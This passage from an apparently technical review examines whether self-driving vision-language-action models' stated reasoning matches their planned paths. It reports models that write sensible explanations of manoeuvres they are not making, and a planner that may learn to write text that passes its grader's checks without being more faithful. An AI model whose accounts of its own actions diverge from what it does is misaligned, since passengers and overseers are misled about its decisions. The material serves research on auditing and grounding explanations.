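Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, propose a more general explanation, the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. It holds that current training produces models that plan from shortcuts and write their reasoning separately. The main shortcut is text in the prompt that gives the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal. In ordinary traffic, these alone predict the car's path over the next three seconds quite well.

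For one study, researchers built a dataset of about 50,000 real driving samples and trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the reasoning or some of the inputs removed. The version that wrote reasoning before planning scored 92.56 for how closely it matched expert driving over three seconds. Without reasoning, the score was 92.58. A version with neither reasoning nor images scored slightly higher, at 92.92, while a version with images and reasoning but no motion or route information scored 54.56. A second base model, LLaVA-1.6, also did as well without images and reasoning as with them.

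Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one model's path depends on its text. They are right about the comparisons, since a model trained without reasoning may learn another way to drive. However, in the current version of *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues also test this dependence directly. They replaced the decision in a trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. The rest of the reasoning was unchanged and may have carried some information, but a model whose path depended on the stated decision should have scored much worse.

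They also changed the motion data. Adding a false sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed shifted the end of the planned path by 5.89 m on average, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path, the model wrote correct reasoning for one direction but planned to go the other in every sample they inspected, so a passenger would read a sensible explanation of a manoeuvre the car was not making.

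The hypothesis fits these models well but does not extend to all VLAs. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, clearly responds to the meaning of its text in two independent sets of tests. The scores also cover only three seconds, and mostly scenes where continuing as before is a good plan. Reasoning might matter more when the recent path doesn't indicate what the vehicle should do next, for example when a child runs out from behind a van.

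### Knowing the cause and acting on it

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which objects in a scene affect how the car should drive. It separates objects into three kinds: active ones, such as a green light that lets the car proceed; dormant ones, such as a pedestrian who would matter if she stepped off the kerb; and distractors, such as a van parked out of the way. The benchmark has 7,285 questions. It also gives a path the car should take for each of 1,000 hypothetical changes, such as the light being red instead of green.

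The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which builds on a model from the same family, answered 36.9% correctly, though the scoring counted unreadable answers as wrong. Models often failed to adjust their driving to a hypothetical change. ORION planned essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive in 89.0% and Alpamayo 1.5 in 34.0%.

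Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are decoupled, partly because answering skill and the accuracy of the planned path were almost uncorrelated across the 13 models (r = −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.5. Even a correlation of exactly zero would mean only that models that answer well don't drive especially well, and a given model could still act on its own text. The unchanged paths are better evidence, although they show how models handle a hypothetical question, not whether their everyday explanations are true.

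Chembu and colleagues also replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 with five incompatible texts, including an emergency stop and turns to either side. The path did not change, which conflicts with the results of both Nguyen and Manalu. The test used a single scene, a car accelerating through a green light, and the images may have largely determined the path. But the path still did not respond to the texts when the researchers hid the images and the car's motion history, which is when the text should have mattered most. The replaced text may never have reached the planning network in this set-up. Nguyen's and Manalu's tests deserve more weight because they were broader and included checks on the replacement procedure.

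### Whether decisions respond to human reasons

A driver may overtake a cyclist because it is safe, traffic is building up behind, or the cyclist dislikes being followed. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether such considerations change a model's decision. They showed three versions of GPT-4.1 a simulated road on which the car had followed a cyclist for 24 seconds. The other lane was empty, but a double solid line made overtaking illegal. Most experts in an earlier study had recommended overtaking anyway.

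Without further guidance, all three models stayed behind the cyclist in every run. The researchers then added 13 kinds of human reasons to the prompt, including safety, legality, efficiency, comfort and fairness, with rules for weighing them. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, the mini version in 15 and the nano version in none. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the counts rose to 30, 28 and 8.

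The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 with an oncoming car and varied the circumstances. In their statistical model, the chance of overtaking rose from 12.4% to 74.3% as the time to a possible collision with the oncoming car increased from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds. A vehicle waiting behind raised the chance from 12.4% to 34.9%. A passenger in a hurry lowered it to 5.6%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Whether the car had followed the cyclist for 12 or 24 seconds made no measurable difference, so "overtaking because we have waited a long time" would have been a doubtful explanation for GPT-4.1's behaviour.

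The length of the explanation also affected the decision. With an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, GPT-4.1 chose to overtake in 93% of runs when it could explain at length and in none when it had to be brief. On the empty road, it chose to overtake more often with a brief explanation (97% of runs) than with a long one (77%). If one model both decides and explains, asking for an explanation short enough for the passenger's screen could change how the car drives.

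These results show that reasons in a prompt can alter a decision, but not that the explanation the model then writes gives the reasons that determined that decision. Suryana and colleagues checked 360 explanations and found that all of them acknowledged the ban on overtaking, whether or not the model overtook, so that acknowledgement can't explain the model's choice.

### What a passenger may infer

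Suppose the car slows at the crossing, the screen shows the VLA's explanation, "Slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing", and the passenger can see the pedestrian. The passenger may reasonably infer that the model has registered the pedestrian, at least if it resembles the models that stopped mentioning objects after they were erased. But she can't infer that the pedestrian made the car slow, or that the car would have kept its speed if the crossing had been empty. She also can't tell from the explanation what the car will do if the pedestrian stops halfway.

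Many explanations in a row that fit the scene are only weak evidence that a model is reporting its real reasons. Suppose a model whose explanations state its real reasons produces one that fits the scene 95% of the time, and a model whose explanations are made up does so 90% of the time. Each fitting explanation then multiplies the odds that the stated reasons are real by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so ten of them less than double the odds. An explanation that doesn't fit is more informative because it halves the odds.

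For a supervising driver, the car's motion is better evidence of what the car is doing than the text on the screen. If the screen shows "yielding to pedestrian" and she feels no braking, she should brake, because several of these models can describe one manoeuvre while planning another. If the text is "road clear" while someone is standing at the kerb, she has reason to be alert even in a car whose text influences its driving, because the mistake may affect the braking.

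## Tying each claim to sensor, map and planner data

Researchers can check an explanation in the laboratory by rewriting the model's text or erasing a pedestrian from its images, but a car on the road needs a quicker check. Grounding links each claim in the explanation to the data that support it. Most of these data are already on board. The car tracks objects with cameras and often with lidar and radar, many AVs carry a detailed map, and the planner has computed where the car will go next.

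A model could also check its own answers without any of this. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates such self-contained methods from those that use outside knowledge, which in driving might mean detailed maps, databases of traffic rules or earlier sensor data. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* tested a self-contained check on 1,000 street images. LLaVA listed the road users in each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four lists supported the first. The check accepted five of 310 wrong responses, but it also accepted only 57 of 690 correct ones, so a car that used it would tell passengers almost nothing. The models also took about six seconds to respond, which is too slow for explaining what the car is doing now.

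### Checking one claim at a time

A check against the car's own data could work like this:

1. Split the sentence into claims about objects, places, motion, relations and the car's action.
2. Match each object to a tracked object, and compare its class, position and velocity with the claim.
3. For relations such as "in our lane", combine the tracked object with the map and the planned path.
4. Compare the stated action with the planned trajectory and the car's measured speed.
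5. Label each claim supported, contradicted or unclear.
6. Keep the supported claims. If a claim fails but a more general one passes, soften it ("a cyclist" becomes "someone"). Drop the rest.
7. Write the sentence again from what is left, and log every claim with its evidence.

The three labels resemble those in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), which gives instructions for judging driving text from four camera frames as "yes", "no" or "unclear". "Unclear" covers cases such as a traffic light that is illegible in every view. A true description still gets a "no" if it leads to the wrong action, as when the text says "Keep speed, the light is green" but the car ahead is braking. Because the label applies to the whole text, an otherwise accurate explanation gets a "no" if it mentions one invented sign. Labelling claims separately makes it possible to remove the sign and keep the rest.

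*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) uses an AI judge to assign the labels. The judge must first record a simple fact, such as whether every cited object is clearly visible, and then derive its verdict from that fact by a fixed rule. This should make it less likely to approve a text because it is fluent. But the judge still has to read the images correctly, and it may have the same trouble with a distant pedestrian as the model that wrote the text.

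*VeriDrive* (2026) replaces much of this judgement with fixed rules, which test, for example, whether a path leaves the drivable area or enters a lane with a red light. Its training records give each road user and road element an identifier. Identifiers are useful in explanations too, because "track 17" refers to one person when "a pedestrian" could mean several. However, the rules use a dataset's annotations, and a car in traffic has only its own detections.

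*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) gives a rule for automatically classifying the car's action from any trajectory. The car is stopping if its planned speed after three seconds is below 0.5 m/s. Otherwise, it is slowing or accelerating if its speed changes by more than 1 m/s, and keeping its speed if not. By this rule, the decision stated by MindDrive, an earlier vision-language-action model, disagreed with its planned trajectory in 83.5% of simulator frames. For yielding actions alone (stopping or slowing), the figure was 19.8%.

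When text and trajectory disagree, the text is usually wrong. In recorded frames that Zhang and colleagues could check against an expert's driving, MindDrive's text was wrong in 71% of the conflicts and its trajectory in 13%. A program that finds a mismatch should therefore normally correct the text to match the trajectory.

However, the plan can change before the car has carried it out. On ten simulated routes, the decision stated by Zhang and colleagues' own model disagreed with the planned trajectory in only 1.8% of frames, but with the motion that followed in 52.4%. The check in step 4 therefore needs the measured speed as well as the plan.

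### The crossing in numbers

This example of how the check might run at the crossing uses invented numbers. The car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) in a lane 3.5 metres wide. A VLM has drafted the sentence "Slowing down because a child and a dog are crossing ahead." The program keeps claims with a confidence of at least 0.9.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car is slowing | Planned speed falls from 10 to 1 m/s in three seconds, and the car is already braking | Keep |
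| A child is there | Track 17 is a person (confidence 0.96), but lidar gives a height of 1.7 m | Soften to "a pedestrian" |
| A dog is there | No track or unexplained lidar points near the person | Drop |
| The person is ahead | Track 17 is 20 m away, and the map shows a crossing 19 to 23 m away | Keep |
| The person is crossing | Track 17 has moved 0.6 m to the left in half a second | Keep |
| The person is in the car's way | At constant speed, the car would arrive in two seconds, when she would be 2.6 m from the kerb and in its lane | Keep |
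| The person is the reason | Without track 17, planned speed after three seconds would be 8.3 m/s | Keep |

The passenger hears "Slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing ahead."

The program should label the dog "contradicted" only if the lidar would have detected one. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.2° apart, they hit objects 20 metres away at intervals of about 7 cm, so a dog half a metre long would normally reflect several of them. At 100 metres the spacing is 35 cm, and a dog might reflect one beam or none, so the program should label it "unclear". The passenger's sentence would leave out the dog in both cases, but an engineer who reads the log needs to know which label applied.

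No sensor records why the car braked. The program can test the stated reason only if the planner takes a list of objects as input, in which case it can delete the pedestrian (track 17) and plan again. In the example, the car would still slow to 8.3 m/s for the lower speed limit, so the pedestrian accounts for most of the braking but not all of it. An end-to-end model has no such list, so the program can't run this test on it. Fixed rules alone can't confirm the reason either, and *VeriDrive* acknowledges that the faithfulness of explanations needs separate auditing.

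The program also has to run again just before the voice starts, because at 1.2 m/s the woman will have left the car's lane in just under three seconds, about as long as the sentence takes to speak. The threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if the detector's confidence is accurate, meaning that about nine in ten detections with that score are correct.

### What each sensor can settle

Each source of evidence can settle some claims and is nearly useless for others.

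| Source | Can settle | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Class, colour, traffic-light state, writing on signs | Exact distance from a single frame, or anything lost in darkness, glare or fog |
| Lidar | Distance, size, shape, and movement across several scans | Colour, writing or traffic-light state; small objects far away; much of the scene in thick fog or spray |
| Radar | Distance, and speed towards or away from the car, including in fog and darkness | Class, exact outline, or sideways speed from a single measurement |
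| Map | Lanes, crossings, stop lines and permanent speed limits | Anything that moves or has changed since the last update |
| Planner output | The speed and path the car intends | Whether the objects it reacts to exist |

Radar is a poor witness at the crossing for a geometric reason. It measures speed from the change in frequency of the reflected wave, which captures only the part of the motion along the line of sight:

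v_r = v cos θ

Here v is the pedestrian's speed and θ is the angle between her direction of travel and the line from her to the radar. She is walking almost at right angles to that line, so cos θ is close to zero. After correcting for the car's own motion, the radar would measure only about 0.1 m/s of her 1.2 m/s, close to the zero it would measure for a stationary post. Checking the claim that she is crossing therefore requires her position from lidar or cameras at several moments.

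Checking a claim against the map requires an accurate estimate of the car's position. If the woman is only 20 cm past the kerb and the estimate is off by half a metre, the map can't show whether she is on the road or the pavement. The same error matters much less for the claim that she is at the crossing, because the crossing is four metres deep.

### Unsupported claims and omitted facts

Two ratios summarise how well a sentence fits the evidence:

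U = unsupported claims / all claims in the sentence

O = relevant facts omitted / all relevant facts

The draft about the child and the dog made seven claims, two of them unsupported, so U was 2/7, or 29%. After the check, U is zero. Dropping claims can lower U but not O, and a car that says nothing makes no unsupported claims but omits everything. To keep O low, the program also has to go through the tracked objects and identify any that the sentence should have mentioned.

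O, the share of relevant facts that the explanation omits, depends on which facts the developer counts as relevant. If both the pedestrian and the lower speed limit count, the finished sentence omits one of the two, the speed limit, and O is 50%. If a fact counts only when removing it would change the planned speed by more than 1 m/s, the speed limit is irrelevant, because the car would brake just as hard for the pedestrian without it, and O is zero.

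The two ratios can rank models differently. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on 1,000 daytime images. GPT-4o reported 154 objects that weren't there and missed 2,123 that were, while GPT-4.5 reported 252 that weren't there and missed 1,591. Which model looks better therefore depends on whether false or missed detections, of pedestrians for example, are the greater worry. These models are old, but the trade-off applies to newer ones too.

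GPT-4.5 did better on the study's combined rate of overlooked and invented objects, at 41.0% against 50.8%. Reporting U and O separately is more useful for in-car explanations, because an invented pedestrian usually matters, while an overlooked parked car may not.

### Giving the model lidar, radar and map data

Developers can give the model more evidence before it writes, instead of correcting a sentence afterwards. The simplest way is to include the evidence as text in the prompt. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) does this with data about the scene, for a VLM that answers driving questions. In one case it reports, the model still described a nonexistent construction site, so supplying facts does not stop a model from inventing others.

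Zhang and colleagues' model turns its own detections into short sentences and uses them to limit which driving decisions it can make. For example, if a red light's stop line is within reach, the traffic rules prevent the model from keeping its speed or accelerating. The model therefore can't choose a decision that contradicts the light it reported, though it can still choose wrongly among the remaining ones.

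Words lose detail, however. Another method converts each kind of data into tokens of the sort a language model processes internally. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, do this for a front-camera image, an overhead map and the next point on the route. Their system, XYZ-Drive, draws the map as a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, each covering 10 cm, and one network turns this picture into tokens while another does the same for the camera image. The route tokens g then collect information from both:

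g′ = softmax(gKᵀ / √d) V

K and V each hold one representation of every image and map token, and d is the size of each representation. Attention compares each route token with every row of K, and the softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. The output for each route token is the weighted average of the rows of V, so a token for a left turn can draw mainly on the left of the image and map. A language model with 11 billion parameters uses these outputs to steer, set the speed and write a short rationale.

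XYZ-Drive completed 95% of its test drives without a major infraction. This fell to 88% without the map and 84% with the camera alone. When the map was drawn with 40 cm pixels, which blur lane edges, the system completed 90%. The map helped the driving, but Patapati and colleagues did not measure whether it made the rationales more accurate.

The map also covers only 25.6 metres from edge to edge. If the car is in the middle, the map ends 12.8 metres ahead and would not show a crossing 20 metres away. The system placed the car on the map using its exact recorded position, but a car in traffic has to estimate its position.

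Patapati and colleagues argue that producing the action and the explanation in one pass prevents mismatches between them, but the text-replacement tests on ORION and Alpamayo make this doubtful.

Lidar is harder to add because it produces a cloud of points in space, while VLMs learn mostly from ordinary pictures. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* notes that VLMs are not naturally compatible with lidar and leaves the combination to future research. Engineers can draw the points as an overhead picture, train a separate network to convert them into tokens, or run a conventional detector and supply its output as text. The detector's output is the easiest to check afterwards because a program can look up each object's class and position, but anything the detector missed is lost. Engineers can add radar data in the same three ways.

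### Marking the region a phrase refers to

A passenger or engineer can check a phrase more easily if the system highlights the part of the image it refers to. Wayve offered an early version of this with LINGO-1, which its *Robot car talk* announced in September 2023 as an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning that it commented on driving and answered questions but did not control the car. Two months later, *Wayve adds referential segmentation ‘show and tell’ capability to LINGO-1 VLAM* (James, 2023, in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International) described a feature that highlights the objects LINGO-1 is talking about. The feature uses referential segmentation, which takes a phrase such as "the pedestrian on the right" and selects the pixels that belong to it.

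According to the press release, LINGO-1 could explain which factors affected its driving decisions, but highlighting the objects it mentions can't confirm this. If the commentary mentions a pedestrian and a litter bin is highlighted, anyone can spot the mistake, but a correctly highlighted pedestrian doesn't show that she made the car brake. NVIDIA's *Riding the Wayve of AV 2.0, Driven by Generative AI* describes the successor, LINGO-2, as a driving model that links vision, language and action to explain and determine driving behaviour.

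Later systems obtain the region in different ways. UniDrive, the hazard model, writes the coordinates of a box after its description. *F-LMM* (2025), a method not specific to driving, uses a multimodal model's attention maps, which record how strongly each word draws on each part of the image. For key phrases such as "two elephants", these maps already contain rough outlines of the objects, and F-LMM turns them into precise regions. It leaves the model unchanged, so a developer could add highlighting without altering the text the model writes.

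A highlighted region also helps the automatic check. The program can project the lidar points onto the camera image and find which ones fall inside the region. If they belong to track 17, the program can link the phrase "a pedestrian" to that track's distance and speed. If they lie on a flat surface, the pedestrian may be a picture on the side of a bus.

A highlight doesn't necessarily show what caused an action, though some explanation tools give that impression by colouring the pixels that supposedly influenced a network. Patapati and colleagues cite experiments in which many such pictures stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. Randomising the weights erases everything the network has learned, so the pictures that didn't change can't show how it decides.

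### CW-Net: a planner that decides through named concepts

CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network, directly addresses the cause of wrong explanations. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional changed a planner so that everything it uses for its final choice has a human-readable name. News reports about the system in September 2026 trace back to *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, a paper in *Nature* by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026).

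The original planner receives a list of objects from the perception software. It generates 146 candidate trajectories, and an encoder E combines each candidate τ with a summary h of the scene. A final layer then scores how closely the candidate resembles human driving, and the car follows the one with the highest score. CW-Net replaces this layer with two new parts. A classifier C estimates how strongly each named concept applies, and a new scoring layer R′ receives only these estimates:

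chosen trajectory = the τ that maximises R′(C(E(h, τ)))

The concepts include "close to another vehicle" (within three metres), "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to cyclist", "intersection" and "slow". One version had eight concepts and another ten. Kenny and colleagues trained only the new parts of the network, using labelled driving scenes, to recognise the concepts and to choose the same trajectories as the original planner. In simulation, the driving results changed by less than 1%.

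Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the planner ranks the trajectories using only the concepts. This is a much stronger guarantee than a VLA's stated reasoning offers, but it applies only to the concepts as a set. The display shows how strongly each concept applies to the chosen trajectory, not how much it contributed to the score. "Approaching stopped vehicle" could read 72% even if another concept determined the choice, so finding out which one made the car stop still takes an experiment.

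The names are also only approximate. On scenes kept back from training, average precision was 23% and average recall 77%, so the classifier found most scenes where a concept applied, but when it reported a concept, the scene's label usually didn't match. It worked well for "slow" and hardly at all for "close to cyclist". Kenny and colleagues consider the weak concepts useful, because a planner that can't tell red lights from green ones will fail at junctions, and the display would expose this. That is a good argument for engineers, but someone who takes the displayed names at face value will often be wrong about the street.

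### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues ran CW-Net in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the car used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. The researchers tested the explanations when something odd happened, without planning the incidents.

In one incident, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was responsible, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When he manually moved the car away from the parked cars, the reading fell and the car drove on, which makes the explanation convincing. CW-Net's guarantee does not apply here, because this test used a variant in which the classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer and did not influence the choice.

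Elsewhere on the track, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But shortly before each stop, the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped at the same place with a similar reading, so the cone was not the cause. The remaining explanation is that the planner had grouped the scene with training scenes in which a stopped vehicle was ahead, and had reacted accordingly.

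Kenny and colleagues write that the planner "incorrectly detected a stopped vehicle". This reading came from the planner's concept layer, which is downstream of perception. The paper doesn't establish that the car's sensors had detected a phantom vehicle, or that the perception software had put one on its list of objects.

In the third incident, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but the reading for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. After noticing this, the driver began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive data about cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked.

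An explanation such as "Stopping for a cyclist" would have passed a claim-by-claim check in this incident. The cyclist was there, perception was tracking him, and the emergency system was braking to avoid him. But a supervising driver would take the sentence to mean that the planner was handling cyclists, when only the emergency system was. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* suggests that a driver who knew the planner wasn't handling them could slow down or take over sooner. The check would therefore have to record which component had commanded the braking.

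### Whether the explanations helped other people

In the first user study, Kenny and colleagues showed recordings of the three incidents to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do under changed conditions, for example without the cone. They then watched the recordings again with the CW-Net display and answered the same questions. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved their understanding, either by switching to the right reason or by becoming more confident in it. Those who improved also tended to make better predictions.

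This is encouraging, but all three recordings came from incidents in which the obvious reason was wrong and the display pointed to a better one. The study had no control group, and it didn't test what people do when the display points to the wrong concept.

A second study used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. A person drove while CW-Net ran in the background, and the researchers selected scenes where the person drove much as the planner would have. They analysed answers from 99 people; 51 saw the concepts and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead. After each video, participants were asked what the car was registering, why it was behaving as it was, and what it would do if something changed.

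The table compares the groups using Cohen's d, the difference in average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Positive values favour the CW-Net group.

| Question | Surprising events | Ordinary events |
|---|---|---|
| What the car registers | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Why it acts | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| What it would do | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The result for predictions matters most, because the display partly shows the answers to the other two questions. The effect was medium-sized but uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 1.01.

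Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no significant harm in ordinary situations, but the value of −0.51 is a reason for caution. It was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, though a rough calculation puts its uncorrected 95% interval at −0.9 to −0.1. People who saw the concepts may have understood ordinary events, which make up nearly all of a ride, somewhat less well, perhaps because they looked for meaning in readings that had none.

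Participants also watched at home, without having to drive. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the project's website calls the system a proof of concept and says drivers needed time to interpret the percentages. It is unknown whether the display would prevent crashes.

### When the check repeats the car's mistake

The main limit of grounding an explanation in the car's own data is that the data can be wrong. Suppose the car says "Stopping for a stopped vehicle ahead" about a phantom vehicle. If perception had wrongly listed the vehicle, a claim-by-claim check would find it there, with a position and a speed, and approve the false explanation for the passenger. If the list was empty and only the planner had classed the scene as having a stopped vehicle ahead, the check would find no vehicle and drop the only phrase that explained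 the stop, which an engineer would need to diagnose the error.

Checking claims against the car's data works best on errors the language model makes independently of that data. Suppose a VLM mentions a nonexistent pedestrian in 50 of 1,000 sentences, and the detector registers one at 10 of 1,000 moments. If the two errors are independent, they coincide about once in 2,000 sentences, so the check catches nearly all of the VLM's false pedestrians. But if the VLM writes from the detector's list, it will probably mention the detector's ten false pedestrians too, and all of those mentions will pass the check. Missed detections also let false claims through, because "the crossing is clear" passes if the detector has missed a pedestrian there.

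Requiring two sensors to detect an object before an explanation mentions it excludes more phantoms, but also more real objects. If the sensors err independently and each registers a phantom in a given place 1% of the time, both do so only 0.01% of the time. But if each detects 95% of real pedestrians, both detect only about 90%. Sensors also fail together, for instance in heavy spray, so the actual reduction in phantoms would be smaller. The requirement may still be worthwhile for explanations shown to passengers, provided that the planner continues to brake for objects that only one sensor has detected.

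An engineer still wants the mistake preserved, because "Approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty track leads her to check the planner and its training scenes rather than the cone. Kenny told MIT News that explanations in high-stakes settings must not be misleading, and this one doesn't mislead her. A passenger who looks up and sees an empty road can't tell whether the car has detected something hidden from her or is reacting to nothing. If she can't see the road, she has no reason to doubt that a stopped vehicle is there. "The car detected a stopped vehicle" would be more accurate than "There is a stopped vehicle ahead" if perception had reported one, but many passengers will take the two to mean the same thing.

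## Training for consistency and checking explanations during the drive

Developers can remove errors by checking the model's claims against the car's data, and can also train the model to make fewer errors, usually with reinforcement learning (RL). Since *Alpamayo-R1*, other developers have built their own rewards for agreement between text and action. *WorkDrive* (2026), on driving through roadworks, compares the stated manoeuvre with the average curvature of the planned path. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) uses fixed rules to penalise contradictions between the verbs in the reasoning and the model's final choice of manoeuvre.

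Such rewards can miss wrong explanations. A car follows a curved path both when it steers around a truck and when it keeps its lane on a bend, so curvature alone can't distinguish the two. Comparing verbs with the selected manoeuvre doesn't test the path. If the text is "yield to the pedestrian" and the car brakes, neither comparison can detect that the pedestrian does not exist.

### Better driving without better reasons

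*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. To find out whether RL improves both, the researchers compared Alpamayo before and after RL on 200 recorded scenes. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers also measured which version planned a path closer to the human driver's.

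RL improved the path's sideways accuracy most reliably when it also improved the explanation, but it often did so when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. A developer therefore can't take better driving as a sign of better explanations. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, which seems right for 200 scenes split into six groups. The comparison also can't show that the model ignored its text, since wrong text can still influence a path.

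### Five checks from the image to the path

Foutter and colleagues then trained their own planner to write four things in a fixed order: a description of the scene, a justification, a manoeuvre chosen from a list, and a trajectory covering six seconds. They checked five pairs of these steps for agreement. The failures in the table are invented examples from the crossing.

| Pair | Example of a failure |
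|---|---|
| Image and description | The description mentions a dog that is not there |
| Description and justification | The description has an empty crossing, but the justification cites a pedestrian |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The justification calls for yielding, but the manoeuvre is "set speed tracking" |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | The manoeuvre is "yield", but the car keeps its speed |
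| Justification and trajectory | The justification calls for slowing and the manoeuvre is "speed adaptation", but the car speeds up |

The last pair closes a loophole, because a broad label such as "speed adaptation" can fit a path that contradicts the justification. An output passes only if all five pairs agree:

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

Each R is 1 if the pair agrees and 0 if it does not.

Foutter and colleagues argue that passing every check is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They define a faithful model as one in which each step depends only on the step before it. Everything that shapes the trajectory must then pass through the text, and the steps will agree. But a model that plans from the images alone could also pass all five checks. Ruling this out requires an intervention, such as replacing the text.

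The claim that the checks are necessary rests on a proof that assumes a step produced from the previous one also agrees with it. If a model hallucinates a dog and brakes because of it, an explanation that cites the dog gives the real reason but fails the check on the image and description. That check therefore measures whether the description matches the street, while the other four measure whether the output is coherent. Both matter to a passenger, but the "faithfulness" scores that Foutter and colleagues report are pass rates on these checks and do not measure what caused the action.

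### Pinocchio, a critic used as a reward

RL needs a grade for every output, which means far more grades than people can supply. Foutter and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro label 40,000 outputs, some of which they had corrupted, for instance by swapping in the justification from another scene. To test Gemini's labels, four people labelled 100 of the outputs themselves. Gemini's labels matched the majority's in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on Gemini's labels. This critic, Pinocchio, estimates the probability c that each pair is consistent. On 250 outputs held out from training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and on inconsistent pairs) was 87%.

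The reward combines driving accuracy with the critic's five verdicts:

reward = −ADE + Σ log c

Another small term encourages keeping to the format. The logarithm of c is 0 when c is 1, about −0.1 when c is 0.9, and −2.3 when c is 0.1, so one glaring contradiction carries the same penalty as 2.3 m of extra average displacement error (ADE).

The planner was trained on about 100,000 American driving scenes. The table gives results on about 20,000 German scenes, where Gemini judged consistency.

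| Reward used in training | ADE | Passed all five checks | Description fits image | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory error | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| AI judge with a reference explanation | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

Foutter and colleagues report that faithfulness improved by 4 percentage points over the AI judge and 18 over the trajectory reward. They say driving accuracy worsened, with ADE rising by about 5%, though their tables give 3.7% on the German scenes and 3.0% on the American ones. The extra average error of about 15 cm is small enough to accept if the explanations really are better.

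There are reasons to doubt how much better they are. Almost four in ten outputs still failed at least one check. Pinocchio also did worse than the AI judge at making descriptions fit the image, the check that catches invented objects. Because Gemini both supplied the critic's training labels and graded the results, the planner may partly have learned to produce text that passes Gemini's checks.

The researchers also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their planner responded correctly in both text and path in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the counts are too small to conclude anything about rare hazards.

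Rewards for consistency may also make models worse at answering causal questions. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points lower on these questions than the general-purpose model with the same language backbone. For other driving models, the gap was as small as two points. Chembu and colleagues attribute this variation to the mix of rewards in training, not to model size or architecture. This is plausible, but they compared finished models that differ in many other ways.

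If the car checks explanations on the road, it should not use the same critic that was used to train its planner. A planner rewarded for scoring well with Pinocchio will have learned to avoid the errors Pinocchio detects, but may still make the errors it misses.

### DriveAlignBench: 150 explanations and their trajectories

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a program could compare an explanation with the trajectory while the car drives. They collected 150 such pairs from Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs real drives in 3D, and called the set DriveAlignBench.

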